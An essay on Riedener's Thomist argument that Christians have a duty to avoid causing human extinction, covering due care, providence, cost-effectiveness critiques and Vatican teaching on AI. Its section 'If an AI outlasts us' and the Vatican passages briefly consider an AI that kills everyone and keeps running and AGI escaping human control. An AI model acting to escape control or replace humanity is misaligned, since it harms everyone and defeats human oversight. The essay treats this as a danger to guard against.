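### Weighing and paralysis

This seems inconsistent with his claim that we mustn't weigh the duty against good works, but the two can be reconciled. An ambulance driver may drive faster than a lecturer, because the patient's life counts in deciding how much speed is careless. Such benefits help determine how much care the duty requires, but once that is determined, no amount of charity makes it acceptable to take less. Riedener can say the same about technology. But this concedes a good deal, because if the technology would end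 poverty, the benefit to the poor counts in deciding whether we may take the risk.

Daniel Weiss (2017), in *Aquinas's opposition to killing the innocent*, reads Aquinas more strictly. He argues that Aquinas forbids any act that we can foresee will cause innocent people's deaths, even if we don't intend them. On his reading, the deaths need only be probable, and no greater good can justify them. Weiss is writing about war, where most scholars have assumed that Aquinas would allow unintended deaths among the innocent. If the ban also covered small risks, it would forbid the medical technology, and Riedener's duty would be as strict as he says. But it would forbid the technology even if the risk were one in a billion, and it would seem to forbid building roads as well.

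William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen raise a similar worry in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021) about moral views that treat causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it. If you drive to the shops, you delay other people slightly, which changes what they do next and eventually which children they have. Over the centuries, your trip will lead to many deaths that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and probably prevent about as many. A consequentialist can let the two cancel out, but someone who holds one of these views can't, and so apparently ought to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen think the most promising way out is to accept a very demanding duty to benefit people in the long run. Accepting that duty would bring Riedener much closer to the longtermists.

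Aquinas can avoid this problem more easily, since he doesn't count unforeseen consequences that follow by accident and seldom. Riedener rejects that rule in his footnote, but he can still appeal to due care. You don't know which shopping trips will turn out to be deadly, and you could do equally unpredictable harm by staying at home, so you haven't neglected any precaution. A laboratory that works with dangerous viruses, by contrast, knows the danger and can reduce it. This distinction seems right, but it doesn't settle when the laboratory has done enough. Some risk will always remain, and to decide whether it is acceptable, we have to compare the danger with the burden of further precautions.

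### Whose duty, and at what price?

A duty not to cause extinction applies most obviously to people who might cause it, but Riedener recommends that Christians in general donate. His own example of the duty not to run people over counts against this, because that duty requires drivers to slow down but doesn't require someone without a car to pay for a crossing guard.

Aquinas extends the duty a little further, because he also blames people who fail to remove a danger when they ought to. This plausibly covers regulators and investors, and perhaps voters in countries with nuclear weapons. For a nurse who has no influence over any dangerous technology, a donation to reduce existential risk looks like an ordinary good work. Even if she must do her share of humanity's duty, she may be able to weigh that share against her other obligations, and could then reasonably prefer to help the poor.

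She would also have to ask how much good her money would do, and Thorstad's objections on this point matter to Christians as well. He re-examines a proposal by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to spend 250 billion dollars on reducing the risk of biological catastrophe by one percent of its current level. On their most favourable model, this would cost between 13 cents and 5 dollars per year of life saved. Thorstad finds that the cost rises to between 50 and 200 dollars with a background risk of 20 percent per century, and to between 250 and 1,000 dollars if the spending lowers the risk only in our own century. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about 100 dollars.

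Most of Thorstad's criticisms don't apply to the duty of people who create the danger themselves. He objects that longtermists calculate with the total risk over millions of centuries, when we can control only the risk in our own century and those close to it. But due care concerns only dangers we can do something about. He also argues that the future population may be much smaller than longtermists assume. That would make the act of pride smaller, since we would be preventing fewer lives, but it wouldn't affect Riedener's other two arguments.

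Background risk is harder for Riedener to dismiss, because he treats humanity as a single agent whose great failure would be to destroy itself. At a risk of 20 percent per century, humanity has only about an 11 percent chance of surviving ten centuries (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). If most of that risk comes from our own technology, being careful now would probably just postpone the failure. The best reply is that each generation has its own duty, just as a murderer can't plead that someone else would probably have killed the victim next year. Riedener says something similar when he writes that we, like any later generation, must make sure we aren't the ones who bring about the end. But if each generation has its own duty, his argument depends less on humanity being a single agent than he suggests.

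## Divine providence, artificial intelligence and Vatican teaching

Riedener thinks that belief in providence, God's knowing and loving government of everything that happens, gives us no excuse for carelessness about human extinction. This belief is the main religious ground for doing nothing. A Christian could accept that each generation must take care not to destroy humanity and still see no need to act, because God wouldn't let history end that way. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a different problem for Riedener's argument. He made his case for extinctions that leave no other intelligence in our place, but an AI might kill us and continue to exist.

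### Trusting God and checking the brakes

The argument for inaction rests on Thomist premises. Aquinas holds that God knows everything, can do anything that doesn't involve a contradiction, and loves all existing things. It seems to follow that God will either prevent our extinction or allow it only for the best.

Riedener answers the appeal to providence by comparing extinction risk to the risk of road accidents. Christians who believe that every accident accords with God's will may find that comforting, but they ought to stop at red lights and check their brakes as carefully as everyone else. We don't know God's purposes, so we can't use them to decide how fast to drive. It is hard to see why providence should excuse us from caution about extinction when it doesn't do so on the road.

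Riedener argues that we can't be confident God would prevent human extinction, because God has allowed all the misery we know of. Extinction might still be a special case, since God might protect a species made in his image even if he doesn't protect each motorist. Christ's redemption of humanity might also seem futile if we went extinct two thousand years later. And in Genesis 9, God promises that no flood will ever again destroy all life. But Riedener finds more grim visions of the end in the Bible than promises of a long future. In Revelation 20, for example, the nations gather for war just before the earth and the heavens vanish.

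Neither biblical passage proves much. The promise in Genesis covers only floods. Riedener quotes verses 8 and 11 of the Revelation passage, but in verse 9 fire from heaven consumes the attacking armies. God therefore ends the war, and the people under siege apparently survive. A literal reader would expect human aggression at the end of history, but not human self-extinction. Riedener only needs to show that we can't rule out extinction, and his point about the misery God has already allowed supports this better than the prophecy does.

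Roser (2022), in *Effective altruism as Egyptian gold for Christians*, takes a milder view of what trust in God implies. He thinks Christians should pay more attention to results than they usually do. But he notes that effective altruists want to take responsibility for results into their own hands, whereas Christianity affirms "trustfully letting go of control". In a footnote, Riedener wonders whether this means that Christians may check their brakes half as often as atheists. If so, he finds the view unstable, because he thinks God's existence either leaves the need for caution unchanged or removes it altogether. He can't see why it would justify only limited trust, and he adds that limited trust wouldn't change his practical conclusions anyway.

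This is too hasty, because care and control are different. A driver who slows down in fog takes more care and gives up some control over when she will arrive. A company that delays a dangerous technology does much the same. Giving up control in this sense fits well with Riedener's own account of pride as overestimating our mastery. It would count against trying to steer the next billion years of history, but not against taking precautions.

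### Could humanity fail before Christ returns?

Peter Wygnański (2022), a Catholic priest who was then working on a doctorate in theology at Durham, thinks theology itself has to change. In *A Theologian’s Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, he observes that for most of history no generation could do much to affect whether humanity survived, so believers could simply trust God with the future. Since 1945 they have had to trust God while knowing that people could bring about humanity's end. He compares humanity to a young believer who has a vocation and is free to squander it.

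Wygnański follows Christopher Hays and his colleagues, who argue that God hasn't fixed when history will end and that the timing depends partly on what people do. Some early Christian writers thought so too. Justin Martyr believed that God was delaying the destruction of the world for the sake of the Christians in it, and Tertullian reported that Christians prayed for the delay to continue. Augustine hoped that universal celibacy would bring the end sooner. Wygnański concludes that humanity could fail permanently through its own fault, and that we have no right to assume Christ would return just in time to turn our self-destruction into the proper end of history.

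When Wygnański posted the article on the Effective Altruism Forum, a former Catholic told him that the idea that humanity may die out before Christ returns contradicts the creeds. They say that Christ will come to judge "the living and the dead". Paul expects some believers to be alive on that day, and Jesus promises that the gates of Hades will not prevail against his church, so there must still be people when he comes. Wygnański answered that theologians already have ways of reconciling providence with an individual's freedom to fail and could extend them to the species. He pointed out that people of deep faith still look both ways before crossing the street. The critic thought the comparison failed because Scripture teaches that some individuals will be lost, which theologians only have to explain, but doesn't teach that humanity may die out before Christ returns and seems to teach the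 opposite.

The critic has the stronger argument about the biblical texts, but Christians still have reason for concern, because a handful of survivors would be enough to fulfil the prophecy. According to Genesis, only eight people came out of Noah's ark, and a nuclear war that left eight survivors would be consistent with the creeds.

God might also keep his promise through people who take precautions. Another commenter said he had been certain he would finish his comment, and he finished it by writing it. The critic objected that this leaves out God's active work in the world. Aquinas's account of predestination (I q23 a8) includes that work. He says that people God has chosen for salvation must still pray and do good works, because God brings about their salvation through these means.

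Riedener's argument would still be weaker for Christians who were certain that humanity will last until Christ returns, because they couldn't think that any act really risked extinction before then. They would have to act to prevent death and devastation, and because God might mean to protect humanity through their actions. Mordecai takes this attitude in the Book of Esther. He is sure that help for the Jews will come from somewhere, but he still tells Esther to risk her life by pleading with the king, since this may be why she became queen.

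Wygnański thinks the best thing faith can offer is a motive. Catholics already feel close to saints who died long ago, and he would like them to feel as close to people who will live long after them, and to love them as parents love a child they want before it exists. The duty Riedener argues for doesn't depend on anyone loving future people, since it concerns what we mustn't do. This makes his argument harder to escape, but Wygnański's is probably more likely to get people to make sacrifices.

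### If an AI outlasts us

Riedener counts AI safety among the causes worth supporting, but his core case covers only an extinction that happens before any non-human intelligence has superseded us. It would clearly cover terrorists using an AI to design a virus that killed everyone, if the AI stopped working when the power stations failed. It might not cover an AI that killed everyone and kept running, since that AI might already have superseded us by then. At the end of the paper, he also raises the possibility that we turn into an AI ourselves and leave mankind behind. He asks how each of his arguments would apply to it but leaves the answers for another occasion. The verdicts in this table are therefore inferences from his premises, not his own.

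| Scenario | Natural law | Pride | Value of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI kills everyone and then stops working | Applies | Applies if its makers overrated their control | Applies |
| An AI kills everyone and carries on | Applies | Applies if its makers overrated their control | Applies only if the AI lacks God's image |
| People turn themselves into machines | Probably applies | Probably applies | Applies only if the machines lack God's image |

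The natural-law argument holds up best. It relies on our inclination to have and raise children, and an AI isn't our child in that sense, however much it has learned from us. Riedener wonders whether we might still fulfil our natural end by becoming machines, through the perfection of our ingenuity. Aquinas gives a reason to doubt this in his discussion of the devil's pride (I q63 a3). He says that everything naturally desires to preserve its own nature, so a donkey doesn't want to be a horse, because it would no longer be itself. By the same reasoning, people who became machines wouldn't reach the human end, because they would no longer be human.

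The charge of pride would fit some leaders of AI companies well. They have said the technology could kill everyone, but they keep building it because they believe they can manage the danger.

Only the argument from human value depends on what the AI is like. For Aquinas, intellect makes a creature the image of God. If a machine had intellect in his sense, God's image would survive human extinction. Riedener also asks whether the universe might be more valuable with "a more perfect form of reason" in it.

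The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, states that AI can perform tasks but can't think, and that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, body and soul. A footnote discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. The note maintains that such a system would "still remain functional in nature" even if it appeared truly intelligent. If this is right, the argument from human value applies in full, because even if AI survived human extinction, nothing in the physical world would bear the image of God.

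A Thomist's better reason for denying that a machine could bear God's image is that an intellect requires an immaterial soul, which only God can create. Lacking a living body doesn't settle the matter, since Aquinas's angels have no bodies and still bear God's image. But on Aquinas's view parents can't create souls either, and their children still have them. Alan Turing made this reply in 1950, in the paper that introduced his test of machine intelligence. He wrote that in building thinking machines we would be no more usurping God's power to create souls than we are when we have children. A Thomist may reasonably answer that a human body is naturally suited to a rational soul and a computer isn't, though nobody could confirm this by watching how the computer behaved.

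Christians who remain unsure should still oppose replacement. They believe that human beings bear God's image, whereas the machines that replaced them might be empty imitations, and no one would be left to notice if they were. Opinion outside the churches is more divided. The Vatican observes that some people fear superintelligent machines could eclipse the human person, while others welcome the prospect. A utilitarian who counted only welfare might also have to welcome it if the machines were happy enough.

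### What the Vatican has said about AI

Two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova* with the approval of Pope Francis on 28 January 2025, the feast of Thomas Aquinas. Its paragraphs on war (101 to 103) address existential risk. After discussing weapons that choose their own targets, the Vatican cites some AI researchers' fear that such technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity. It says this danger "demands serious attention", but the "more immediate and pressing concern" is that people with bad intentions will misuse AI.

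The two worries overlap, because someone could misuse AI to cause extinction. Riedener would agree about the danger but give different reasons. The Vatican treats extinction as the latest and worst form of indiscriminate warfare, and doesn't discuss what would be wrong with the end of the species apart from the killing. It also warns against idolatry, arguing that people who look to AI as something greater than themselves end up worshipping humanity, since AI is only humanity's own work. This is close to Riedener's charge of pride, though his charge is about the risks people take rather than what they revere.

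*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), by the Catholic theologians of the International Theological Commission, says that some developers are racing towards AGI without enough caution. It warns that the consequences could escape human control, especially if people let their own abilities weaken. It considers AGI still far off, which many of its developers would now dispute. The passage closest to Riedener's argument uses the philosopher Hans Jonas's principle that we should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of an authentically human life on earth". The theologians complain that some technology enthusiasts treat this principle as a useless restriction on progress.

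They aim their criticism mainly at transhumanists, who want to overcome human limits such as ageing and death, and at posthumanists, who deny that there is any human form worth preserving. The International Theological Commission calls such dreams a kind of "mass distraction" from humanity's most urgent problems. Critics sometimes say the same of people who worry about extinction, but the complaint fits them less well because they want humanity to survive.

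*Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV's May 2026 encyclical on AI and the human person, doesn't discuss extinction through AI. Leo comes closest when he mentions nuclear weapons "capable of destroying all of humanity" and repeats Paul VI's warning that scientific progress without moral progress will in the end turn against us. He is much more concerned with the concentration of power in a few companies, disinformation, unemployment, new kinds of slavery, and war. He wants political institutions that can slow AI down. He also says "alignment", the effort to make AI follow human values, isn't enough if a few people choose the values.

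Leo XIV is firmer than Riedener on replacement, however. He writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". He has transhumanism and posthumanism in mind, but the sentence would also rule out a handover to machines, a question Riedener left open. Leo XIV denies that AI systems have experiences or a conscience, or understand what they produce. He also holds that God gives each person dignity out of love, whatever their abilities, so a machine could not overtake us by being more capable. In Riedener's argument, by contrast, our special value depends on our intellect, which makes a more intelligent machine look like a rival.

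This is a stronger defence against replacement, but it doesn't fully explain why extinction would be wrong. If every person has infinite dignity, we mustn't kill or exploit anyone, but it doesn't obviously follow that there must always be more people. Leo XIV often mentions our responsibility to future generations and takes for granted that they will exist. Riedener's natural-law argument would supply the missing reason why humanity's extinction would be wrong.

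Riedener and Leo XIV are closest on pride. Leo opens with the Tower of Babel, whose builders wanted to reach heaven without God's blessing, and contrasts it with the rebuilding of Jerusalem under Nehemiah, who gave each family its own section of the wall. In Leo's view, whether it is proud to build powerful technology depends on whether the developers accept limits and answer to other people. He tells AI developers that innovation can be a way of sharing in God's work of creation. Riedener would presumably agree, since he too wants to keep the benefits of risky technologies.

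### What believers could do

Riedener wants Christians to support long-term safety through research, donations and campaigning. He says they have reason to donate to this cause rather than to others such as disaster relief. Nothing in the Vatican documents supports that ranking. Leo XIV lists a preferential concern for the poor among his standards for judging technology, and the Vatican says that how we use AI to include the most vulnerable will be the true measure of our humanity. Riedener and the Vatican would therefore give different advice to someone choosing between donating to an AI safety laboratory and donating to famine relief.

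Leo XIV and Riedener have more in common on research and politics. Leo points out that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them and know little about how they work inside, and he calls for more scientific research. He also wants strong laws, independent oversight and human control over any decision to kill. Christians can support all of this for both his reasons and Riedener's. Leo also asks scientists and investors to look beyond their own specialism and consider what their work is for. Riedener's duty of care is strongest for these people too, because they might cause the harm.

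Churches can do things that individual donors can't. In the discussion of Wygnański's article, one commenter recalled a 2014 workshop on climate change at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which Wygnański had attended as an intern. The workshop led to a Vatican report the next year, which partly informed Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato si'*, and the encyclical helped win Catholic support for the Paris climate agreement. The academy could do the same for the risk of extinction.

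Ordinary believers may feel that all this is beyond them. Leo XIV calls that feeling "a polite form of resignation" and quotes a J. R. R. Tolkien character who says that we don't have to "master all the tides of the world". We should deal with the evils of our own time, so that people who come after us have clean earth to till. This is a good way to combine Roser's advice to let go of control with Riedener's insistence on care.

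Riedener's ban on wrongful means makes little difference to research or diplomacy, but it could matter more in an AI company. An engineer who thought her employer was about to release a dangerous system might be tempted to falsify a test result to stop it. Aquinas forbids lying even to save someone from danger (II-II q110 a3), so she would have to object openly, refuse to take part or resign.
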